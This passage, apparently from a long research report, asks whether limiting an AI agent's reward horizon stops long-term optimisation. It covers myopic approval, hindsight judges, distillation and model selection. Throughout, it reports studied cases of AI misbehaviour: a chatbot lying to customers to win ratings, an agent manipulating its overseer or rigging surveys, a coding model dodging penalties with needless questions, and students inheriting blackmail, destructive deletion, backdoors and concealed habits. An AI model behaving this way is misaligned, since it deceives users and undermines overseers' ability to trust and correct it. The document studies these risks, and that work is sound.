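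When the rater scored the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told the customer that two of the products had 8K resolution, although none did. When the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's need before scoring, the trained chatbot told the customer that none of the products was suitable.

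The researchers then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the forecast. An immediate rating depends on the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can inflate, whereas a simulated outcome comes from a model of the world that doesn't take the chatbot's sales talk as input, so exaggeration doesn't improve it. They argue that this holds even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the chatbot's words don't affect them.

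Farquhar and colleagues reply that this solves a different problem. Misleading a customer is a single-step hack, which they never claimed MONA would prevent. Using hindsight in ratings encourages multi-step hacks, as happened with the frozen loan officer. For future systems more capable than people, they would keep ratings based on foresight and use other methods against single-step deception.

Each side is right about its own experiment, but the experiments differ in what the agent can change. In the shopping task, the chatbot cannot add 8K resolution to a television after the conversation, so the outcome is reliable evidence about its advice. But the shop agent controls much of what a rater would see on day 28. If the developer showed the rater glowing survey results, real or simulated, and asked her to rate the agent's work on day 2, she would rate the panel highly.

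A developer under a one-day cap can probably get much of the benefit that Liang and colleagues found without showing raters what happens later. The "outcome" in their study mostly revealed whether the product had the feature, which was already settled during the conversation. A rater with the product's specifications could have caught the lie immediately. This won't work when the quality of the advice depends on later events, such as whether a recommended supplier delivers on time next month. The developer then has to either rely on a rater whom the agent can mislead or use a result that the cap forbids.

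### Is approval only reward in another form?

AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated the value of approval in 2020. Shah later became the senior author on MONA. Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder for no clear gain in safety. A developer who trains a Go program with outcome rewards only has to recognise a win, whereas an overseer who trains it with approval has to know which moves are good. Ngo thought that this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

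He also argued that the distinction between the two kinds of training is shallower than it looks. Like the identity in Choudhury's paper, which can turn any table of scores into a reward, Ngo's formula converts the approval M(s, a) into an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest approval available in the next situation, discounted by one step. An agent trained on the total of R over the whole task should learn the same behaviour as a myopic agent trained on M. To see why, add up the rewards over an episode. Most terms cancel, which leaves

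M(s₀, a₀) − γ[max M(s₁, ·) − M(s₁, a₁)] − γ²[max M(s₂, ·) − M(s₂, a₂)] − …

Each bracket is the approval the agent gave up by not taking the most approved action. The brackets are never negative, so the agent gets the highest total by taking the most approved action every time, as the myopic agent does.

The conversion proves that the label "myopic" is little guide to the behaviour that training rewards. If seizing control of the survey earns high approval, the training will reward it, whatever its horizon. But myopic and ordinary training are equivalent only with a particular deduction in the reward. At every step, Ngo's reward subtracts the best approval that the agent could earn next, so the agent gains nothing by steering towards situations in which the overseer gives high marks. Developers who write rewards for profit or customer ratings do not normally include such a deduction. If they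 simply add up a month of approvals, the agent does gain by reaching those situations. Ngo also noted that his argument assumes the agent cannot tamper with the training process. He accepted that if it can, tampering that raises the score at certain moments would change an ordinary agent's behaviour much more than a myopic agent's.

Shah agreed that a myopically trained model may still think far ahead. He favored approval because a small error in it is unlikely to have catastrophic results, since the overseer would have to approve the dangerous steps. A small error in an ordinary reward can have such results, because many simple rewards make it useful to gain power or resources. He mentioned a well-known failure in which an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling.

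Ngo replied that this holds only while the approval is too weak to be useful. If an overseer approves whatever she expects to bring in more berries, and gaining power would do that, she will approve of gaining power. Shah answered that the overseer would object when she saw what the agent was doing. Ngo pointed out that an overseer who can notice this could also penalise it in an ordinary reward. Another participant thought that a dangerous plan would need many separate ratings to favour it, but Ngo didn't consider them separate, because the overseer bases them all on the same forecast.

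Ngo gave an example of how an overseer could be manipulated through her own forecast. A model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book to rate the first paragraph. If the model plans to include propaganda for AI, imagining the book in enough detail might persuade her. Ngo argued that a forecast too vague to persuade her would also be too vague to train a model that does ambitious work. For example, to approve the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months in advance, she would need to foresee the design in detail.

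Shah's answer was to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for instance by giving her AI assistants or having two models argue in front of her. He conceded that myopic training may have little or no advantage if the agent is more capable than its overseer.

The exchange that matters most for the cap was about when the overseer should rate actions. Shah suggested that the overseer could watch a whole attempt and then rate each action. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because the algorithm still optimizes over only one step but the ratings depend on real consequences. He pointed out that if the first N actions trick the overseer into liking the result, she will approve all N, just as ordinary training would reinforce them. Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over N actions should not wait that long to rate them. If the shop's manager rates day 2 after reading the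 accounts for day 28, training optimizes for outcomes 26 days ahead, even with γ set to 0.

Ngo shows that the form of the training does not guarantee safety, and that an overseer who waits to see results before approving lets information about outcomes back into training. He does not show that approval based on forecast results is as dangerous as approval based on observed ones, and the later loan experiment is evidence against this. In that experiment, hacking returned when approval was based on completed decisions, but not when the rater saw only the summary. Shah's claim about small errors is plausible but unproved, and it depends on the overseer recognising dangerous steps. Larger errors can do harm. In the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA with very noisy approval was worse at avoiding the hack than MONA with no approval.

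### Approval from a trained model

A developer is unlikely to have a person rate every action, so a model trained to imitate the overseer would usually supply the approval. Heath began to test this kind of learned approval in the camera gridworld. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first classifier's probability minus the second's.

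| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original team's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (original team's data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained approval model (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed at the task most of the time, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to learn to block a camera first. Heath also makes this point. His training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most configurations only once. We can't tell from these runs whether full training would have led the agent to learn the intended behaviour or rediscover the hack.

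Training the second classifier also required someone to know what the hack looked like and label examples of it, which MONA is meant to make unnecessary. This is easy in the gridworld, but a developer who could do it for the shop could penalise the hack directly. Heath did not test approval based on replays by the overseer or the agent, so the part of the range where problems appeared in the loan experiment remains untested in the gridworld.

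### Judges who know the ending

Semi-myopia has since become a common engineering technique. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a frozen judge reads the complete attempt and the correct answer, then marks each search "Good" or "Bad", and the system turns these marks into a reward for each turn. These tasks are short, but a developer could use the same design in the shop by giving a judge the month's diary and accounts and asking it to mark each of the 30 days. The marks alone would look like an ordinary process reward.

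Other methods use the outcome by comparing action probabilities. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates how necessary each action in a successful attempt was to the success. The method does this by running the agent's own model a second time with the outcome included. Suppose the shop agent would normally switch suppliers with a probability of 10%, but the probability is 20% given that the month ended in a large profit. The ratio of 2 suggests that the switch contributed to the profit, so it gets extra credit. The method needs no learned critic, so a rule against critics would not cover it. *GraphHCA* (2026), published six months later, develops the same principle, giving more weight to actions that become more probable once the outcome is known.

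A judge can also score a turn by estimating what would have happened otherwise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a method called C3, which takes the attempt's actual reward and subtracts an estimate of the reward if the agent had taken some default action instead. A language model usually makes the estimate without rerunning the task. Although the estimate is a forecast, the distant outcome still enters the score through the actual reward.

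All of these judges look at the outcome of the action they are rating, so even the narrow wording of the sample cap forbids using them over a month-long task. User feedback is harder to classify. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on users' reactions to Meta's assistant, Meta AI. The researchers considered three signals, a "Love" reaction, a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and checked how each was related to whether people were still using the assistant 8 to 14 days after they first used it. For example, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds of staying. The researchers chose "Love" as the main signal partly because it had the strongest positive relationship with staying, and partly because it tended to go with encouraging and positive responses. They then trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions.

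A user can press "Love" seconds after reading a response, so each reward meets a one-day cap. But the researchers chose that reward partly based on results from up to two weeks later. If people who used "Love" had tended to leave, the researchers would presumably have trained the assistant on a different signal. This choice passes on little information about outcomes, since picking one of three signals conveys less than two bits. More would get through if a developer tested hundreds of signals, or combined them in whatever proportions best predicted which users stayed. The resulting reward would then act as a critic, using users' immediate reactions to estimate whether they will still be there two weeks later.

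Some user signals are delayed results. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes updating a coding model from the behaviour of its users. In live comparisons, edits by the improved model were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The time horizon of a signal like edit survival depends on when the developer checks whether the edit is still there. The company can produce a new version in about five hours, and it wants the training data to come from the version it is updating, so results that arrive a week later would be little use for that update.

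A short cycle did not stop the model from exploiting its users' reactions. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), the reward penalised unwanted edits, and the model learned to avoid the penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. It asked more and more questions and made far fewer edits, until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Asking a needless question takes one step, so a cap of any length would have allowed it.

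## Does copying a model trained on long horizons carry the training pressure across?

A developer can also stop scoring the shop agent and train it to copy another model. Suppose the developer trains one model, the *teacher*, on each month's final profit, with no cap. The developer then trains a second model, the *student*, to imitate the teacher one day at a time, and deploys only the student in the shop. The student's training includes no profit figures, so that training breaks no rule about rewards. But if customer panels had led to bad surveys, the teacher would not have learned to start them, and neither would the student. The student's effective horizon is therefore a month.

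Training one model to imitate another is called *distillation*. Developers mostly use it to get a smaller, cheaper model that keeps much of the original's skill.

### Three ways to copy

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three forms of distillation. In the formulas below, x is a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and training aims to minimize the loss L.

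In plain imitation, or *supervised fine-tuning*, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to make each of its tokens more likely:

L = −E[ Σᵢ log π_S(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ], with x written by the teacher

The student sees only the tokens that the teacher happened to choose. In the second form, the student matches the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token:

L = E[ Σᵢ KL( π_T(· | earlier tokens) ‖ π_S(· | earlier tokens) ) ], with x written by the teacher

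KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the teacher assigned a 60% probability to restocking and 40% to waiting, the student learns both numbers from a single example.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student does the writing and the teacher only scores it:

L = E[ Σᵢ ( log π_S(xᵢ | earlier tokens) − log π_T(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ) ], with x written by the student

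On-policy distillation penalizes the student for writing tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the teacher does. It also gives the student practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which a good teacher's texts would rarely contain. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

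On-policy distillation takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the team behind Qwen3, a family of open models. In that team's tests, reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a mathematics contest to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as other models whose developers report using it or something close to it, and DeepSeek V4 is another.

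### A horizon of one token

On-policy distillation usually runs on reinforcement learning software, with a reward for each token of

r = log π_T(token) − log π_S(token)

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *OPD+* that setting the discount factor γ to 0 gives each token credit only for its own reward. Thinking Machines Lab sets it to 0, so training optimises each of the student's tokens without accounting for later ones. The company calls a higher discount factor more mathematically correct but found that it did not improve performance. Training of this kind is completely myopic and would satisfy a cap of one day or even one step. The developer can score the student before it finishes a task.

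The teacher supplies the foresight, and in one idealised case we can calculate exactly how much. Many developers, like Choudhury, penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its starting point π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against penalty is

π_T(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward to expect after action a, minus any later penalties, and V(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

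log π_T(a | s) − log π₀(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β

If the student also starts from π₀, the left-hand side is its reward at the start of on-policy distillation. The right-hand side is the long-run advantage of the action.

In the earlier example, starting a customer panel on day 1 was worth 73.7 points by the end of the month, and not starting one was worth nothing. Suppose π₀ starts a panel half the time and β is 50. The trained teacher then starts one 81% of the time. When it scores the student, it gives +0.49 for starting a panel and −0.99 for not starting one. The difference is 1.47, and multiplying it by β gives back the 73.7. The student's score on day 1 therefore reflects the survey on day 30, even though the score covers only the next token. Real teachers only approximate this formula, but the example explains why a rule against learned critics would not be enough, since the teacher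 does the work of a critic but is an ordinary language model.

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" in the sense that a high score means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. That doesn't help if the teacher's scores are a poor guide to quality. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports one pairing in which the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points, and another in which the teacher gave higher scores to overlong, repetitive answers and the student learned to write them.

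### Imitating only the successes

Distillation can also introduce training on outcomes if the developer uses outcomes to choose what to copy. Suppose the developer lets an agent run the shop for many months, discards the months that lost money, and trains the agent to imitate the rest. This is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each month kept and 0 for each month discarded.

The policy gradient here is

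∇J = E[ R(x) ∇log π(x) ]

where x is a whole month of actions and R(x) is its reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets this beside the gradient for imitation, which averages ∇log π over the demonstrations with no R in it. If R is 1 for a profitable month and 0 for any other, the other months drop out:

∇J = (share of months that are profitable) × E[ ∇log π(x), averaged over profitable months ]

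The second factor is the imitation gradient on the profitable months. The two methods therefore change the network's weights in the same direction and differ only in step size. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of +1.

This match is exact only while the agent is still the one that produced the months. After the first update, the records come from a slightly older agent. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what happens if the developer keeps going until the agent fully matches the successful records. The new probability of each action is

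π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q is now the chance of success after taking action a, and V is the average chance of success from that situation. Suppose a month ends in profit 60% of the time if the agent switches to the better supplier and 30% of the time if it doesn't, and the agent currently switches half the time. Overall, 45% of months succeed, and two-thirds of those include a switch. Imitating them raises the switching rate to 67% and the success rate to 50%. If the developer then collects new months and filters again, the switching rate goes to 80%, then 89%. The odds double every round.

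Russo proves that a round of this kind solves a standard reinforcement learning problem, which is to improve a policy as much as possible within a limit on how far it may move. The size of the gain depends on how much the choice of action affects success. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round lifts the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. A single round of filtering therefore does little for subtle strategies. A stricter filter, such as keeping only the most profitable tenth of months, can strengthen the effect, though Russo warns that the stricter target may differ from what the developer wants.

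An inspector could easily miss this. As with SUPO's segments, the developer can cut each profitable month into 30 daily records without changing the gradient. This leaves a folder of short demonstrations with no rewards attached. The developer used the month's profit only to choose the demonstrations, and may have done so long before and deleted the months that failed.

Filters like this are routine in training agents. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) keeps a recorded attempt only if its final program passes a strict test, then trains the model on every action in the attempt. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on 33,000 attempts by other companies' models, filtered partly by whether the final answer was correct. This combines both methods, since those models may have learned from distant outcomes and the filter uses the final outcome.

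### Where an uncapped teacher could come from

The easiest model for a developer to copy is one of its own. A company could apply its cap to the models it releases, train an internal research model without one, and then use that model to teach the released ones. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no further training. It traces two odd behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the internal model that had served as teacher.

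A developer can also copy another company's model, as OffSeeker did. The developer then probably doesn't know how the teacher was trained, so it could not state the student's effective horizon. Anyone can download an open model to use as a teacher, and sometimes its training is public, as with GLM-5.2's use of CompactionRL.

A developer could train a new model to imitate one that predates the cap, then train the next model to imitate that one. Each new model would comply with the cap, and none would need new training on long-horizon rewards.

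The last source is public text, which can influence a model even if its developer never decides to copy another. Developers often publish the texts they use for distillation. Thinking Machines Lab began its own experiment with 400,000 prompts from a public collection whose answers came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. If records of agents at work spread across the web in the same way, they will end up in the text that future models learn to predict. Predicting text uses the same loss as imitating a teacher, so a model whose developer acts in good faith could pick up some of the habits of uncapped agents before the developer's own reinforcement learning starts.

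A fixed teacher limits the pressure it passes on, because the student gets no credit for a survey trick that the teacher never discovered. The developer can remove this limit by training a new uncapped teacher for each generation, much as refitting a critic restores pressure that the first critic missed.

### Habits that the examples do not show

If the teacher starts customer panels in the examples, a student that imitates it will probably learn to start them too. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that this may happen even if the developer deletes every example with a panel in it.

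*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted number and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said cats. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and mostly appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

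Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. With LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network and leaves the rest unchanged, it depended on the size of the add-on, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the evaluation began with the same standard instruction as the training, but 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

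Askin and colleagues tested whether distillation can pass on a willingness to harm people, a more serious trait than a liking for wolves. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then had them teach students on harmless prompts, with another model filtering out any harmful text. All three forms of distillation passed the behaviour on, including on-policy distillation, in which the student never trained on text written by the teacher. In a further test, the researchers discarded the student's harmful answers before every update, and the student still became just as misaligned. On-policy students gave harmful answers 24.5% of the time when trained on mathematics problems, compared with 67.2% when trained on general prompts.

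The teachers and students in that experiment started from the same model. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports a similar result across different base models. Tang and Yen trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of a business goal and one to avoid it. They then trained each student on one teacher's correct answers to ordinary science questions, and tested the students on management decisions that pitted a business goal against someone's safety. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B chose the safe option 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. For students based on IBM's Granite, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

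Much of the gap came from about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. The tokens were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", so a person reading the answers would have been unlikely to spot them. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teacher was a Mistral model.

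### Copying an agent

The closest experiment to the shop is by Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was correct. The teacher then planned safe tasks, such as writing reports, and the researchers threw out every plan that used a destructive tool or a word from a long list that included "remove" and "wipe". They trained students on the remaining plans, then tested them on unclear cases, such as a suspicious file, where the students could delete or choose something milder.

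The students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of this came from the style of the examples. The teacher's plans were very short, and students that copied them learned to act without investigating. Control students, whose teacher was equally terse but had reversible habits, chose destruction 6.9% of the time. The researchers then let the agents look things up before acting and carry out their actions. Students of the deletion-prone teacher permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the untrained model.

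Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test. A language model that checked the filtered plans for destructive intent found it in one of 1,200 plans, and removing that plan did not reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues say the filter itself may pass on information, because which tasks remain depends on which ones the teacher planned to solve by deleting things.

Habits sometimes pass between unrelated models. In Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Google's Gemma 4 blackmailed someone almost every time in a contrived test. Training on Gemma's answers to general prompts passed this habit to a student model based on NVIDIA's Nemotron, but not to one based on Qwen3.5, which blackmailed 0 to 1% of the time. Deleting the role-play prompts from the Nemotron student's training had no effect, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with a better-behaved model's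 cut the student's blackmail rate from 26% to 9%.

| Study and behaviour | Teacher and student | Same base model? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues, harmful answers, imitation | Llama-3.1-8B for both | Yes | 6.7% | 57.6% |
| Same, matching probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B for both | Yes | 6.7% | 71.5% |
| Same, on-policy distillation | Llama-3.1-8B for both | Yes | 6.7% | 67.2% |
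| Dang and colleagues, destructive first action | Llama-3.1-8B for both | Yes | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B | No | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Conmy, blackmail | Gemma 4 to Nemotron 3 Super | No | 4.7% | 26% |

Dang's and Askin's teachers got their habits from brief fine-tuning. No published experiment seems to have taken a teacher that learned a habit from long-horizon rewards and tested whether students inherit it from clean examples. There is evidence for separate parts of that chain. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicates the finding that models which learn to cheat on their rewards during reinforcement learning also behave worse on unrelated tests. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work on realistic training pipelines in which removing the reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. An uncapped teacher that learned to rig the survey might therefore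 teach its students something worse than rigging surveys, but this is a guess.

### What copying can leave behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on abilities that have been suppressed in the original model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. A little further training on Korean quickly restored the ability. They then trained a new, randomly initialized network to match the suppressed model's outputs. The new network learned English, but when trained on Korean it picked the language up much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never seen any Korean. The same happened when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

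A developer might use this as a safeguard by suppressing an uncapped teacher's survey tricks and then distilling it into a fresh network, in the hope that the student would lack them altogether. But the student has to start from random weights, or at least from a heavily scrambled copy of the teacher, which makes training expensive. In most of the experiments where habits passed on, the student was already a trained model. The method also doesn't remove anything the teacher shows in its outputs, including the skill at month-long planning that the developer wants the student to copy.

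On-policy distillation can also fail to transfer behaviour that the student never produces. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used a teacher instructed to answer only in Spanish. Students that learned from the teacher's texts started answering in Spanish, but students that wrote their own texts, with the teacher scoring them under the loss given above, did not. A student that writes in English gives the teacher little Spanish to reward. Similarly, a student that never starts a customer panel will not learn to do so from a teacher that only scores what it does. This protection is limited because developers often begin with plain imitation, as Thinking Machines Lab did, and that can introduce the behaviour for the teacher to reward later.

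### Would a schemer's student scheme?

The table covers only behaviour, but scheming also involves a motive. If two motives produce the same probabilities for every token, none of the three losses can distinguish them. A student that copies a schemer's good behaviour might therefore end up behaving well for ordinary reasons. But if the motive leaves faint traces in the choice of words, as a willingness to accept harm did in Tang and Yen's work, the student might learn the motive from those traces.

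*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It describes student models trained on the answers of teacher models. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to deny a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. When asked directly, the teachers admitted the habit 22% of the time. Students that started from the same model and were trained on the teachers' answers to everyday questions admitted it up to 65% of the time, having picked up the habit faster than they learned to deny it. Removing every training example that displayed the habit made no significant difference. A smaller student with a different base model admitted the habit only 18% of the time, probably because it had learned less about it.

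A schemer would also have to behave differently when it saw a real opportunity, and evidence is mixed on whether students inherit such conditional behaviour. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this behaviour, though the teacher had not learned the rule strongly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a teacher's trigger-dependent behaviour, or backdoor, from lists of numbers.

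Nobody has shown a scheming goal passing from teacher to student. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model can reliably and strategically evade a safety audit, so researchers do not yet have a suitable teacher. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests, in a conjecture that is also untested, that if a model schemes only because training rewarded it for hacks, distilling it on data cleaned of hacks might produce a student that doesn't scheme.

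Researchers could test the milder question now by training two copies of one model to run a simulated shop, one on monthly profit and the other on daily profit. Each copy would then teach a student, using only days on which both copies acted alike. If the monthly-profit copy's student later gave up more of today's profit for next month's than the other student did, it would have inherited the longer horizon from examples that didn't show it.

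## Can choosing among finished models replace the forbidden reward?

Unlike copying, selection doesn't require a model that has already learned from distant results. Suppose the developer trains 20 shop agents on daily profit, with different random seeds and settings. Each agent then runs a shop for a month, and the developer keeps the one that earned the most. No action in training got credit for a result more than a day away, but the developer chose the agent by its profit over a month, so the effective horizon is a month.

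Ordinary training is the *inner loop*, and choosing among the resulting models is an *outer loop*. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one that does best on a benchmark. They also try several learning rates and keep the one that works best. In *population-based training*, they train many models at once and regularly replace the worst with copies of the best. If the benchmark is running a simulated shop for a month, these methods all select for results over a month. The sample cap limits what an action "may be rewarded for", but none of these methods rewards an action.

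### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether an outer loop can undo short-sighted training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both moves:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | +1/2 |
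| Defected last round | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The agent cannot see its previous move, and its policy is a single number that sets how often it defects. A short-sighted learner should defect, which is the desired result in this test. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to get more later, as the shop agent does when it starts a panel.

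The inner loop used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a discount factor of 0. On its own it passed the test, because the agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training with 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. After every T rounds, the outer loop ranked the learners, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusted the learning rates. When the population was large and T was small, the agents often learned to cooperate, although every gradient step still ignored the next round. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and a small T gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

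A prediction task gave the same result. A model had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for both was always zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, but models under population-based training often made a worse guess in one round to make the next round easier.

### Why an interval of one round is enough

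This outer loop ranked learners only by their reward in the last round of each interval, and agents learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single round. The cooperation therefore didn't come from the outer loop adding up rewards over many rounds.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop picks up a correlation between a learner's policy and its situation. Let c be the probability that a learner cooperates. If its policy has been stable, it also cooperated last round with probability c, so its expected reward is

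−1/2 + c − c/2 = −(1 − c)/2

The +c is the benefit of having cooperated last round, and the −c/2 is the penalty for cooperating now. A gradient step that ignores future rewards treats the previous move as fixed, so only the penalty depends on the learner's current choice, and the gradient pushes c down. The outer loop compares learners by their average reward, which includes both terms. A learner with c = 0.9 averages −0.05 a round and one with c = 0.1 averages −0.45, so selection pushes c up.

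The paper's appendix gives an example with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. One of them starts defecting and earns +1/2, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns +1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because of its own previous move. In the third round, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop begins to replace the defectors.

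Optimising over a longer period can also produce cooperation. When the outer loop was a second REINFORCE learner that was trained to maximise total reward over T rounds, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

A different algorithm, *Q-learning*, sometimes failed the test by itself. The version tested averages the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. With a discount factor of 0, agents cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that the paper shows in detail, and 10 of 30 runs failed overall. The behaviour persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds.

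The cause is again a correlation between past and present actions. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually gets a reward of either 0, for cooperating after cooperating, or −1/2, for defecting after defecting. Its average rewards can therefore make cooperating look as good as defecting, although defecting gives a higher reward in every round. The agent sometimes defects at random and gains half a point, which raises the average for defecting. If it then switches to defecting, it starts to get −1/2 and that average falls again.

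This failure occurred only when the researchers gave each agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection and started it in a round that followed cooperation. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect. Even so, a discount factor of 0 in the settings file does not prove that an algorithm will learn short-sighted behaviour.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every round. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy, which is one of its rivals in the ranking. In both small tests, this reduced far-sighted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. But with only 10 learners and an interval of one round,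 agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a larger experiment, which simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small network learned to predict which article a user would click, and the site put that article at the top of the page. Showing a user an article increased interest in its topic among users of that type, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making users more predictable.

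The researchers trained 20 networks at a time and selected them for accuracy. Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among networks with the same accuracy, selection was associated with more change in users' interests only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker networks couldn't exploit the effect. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. The researchers think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the site became less alike over time, so a network that moved to a new copy might need to behave differently.

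Real shops would drift apart too. If the developer rotated 20 agents through 20 shops, an agent that started a panel on Monday would leave it to a competitor on Tuesday, which would remove much of the advantage of starting one. But each agent would face new customers and suppliers every morning. Rotation would remove none of the advantage if the developer ranked whole teams of agents by the combined profit of their shops, because the benefit would stay within the team.

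These learners were tiny, and nobody appears to have published results from the same test on language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes two versions. In the first, researchers could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. In the second, they could fine-tune the model on the game with short-sighted rewards and treat cooperation as a serious warning. In either version, a model might cooperate because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text, or defect because that text included the original paper and it recognises the test.

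### How strong is selection?

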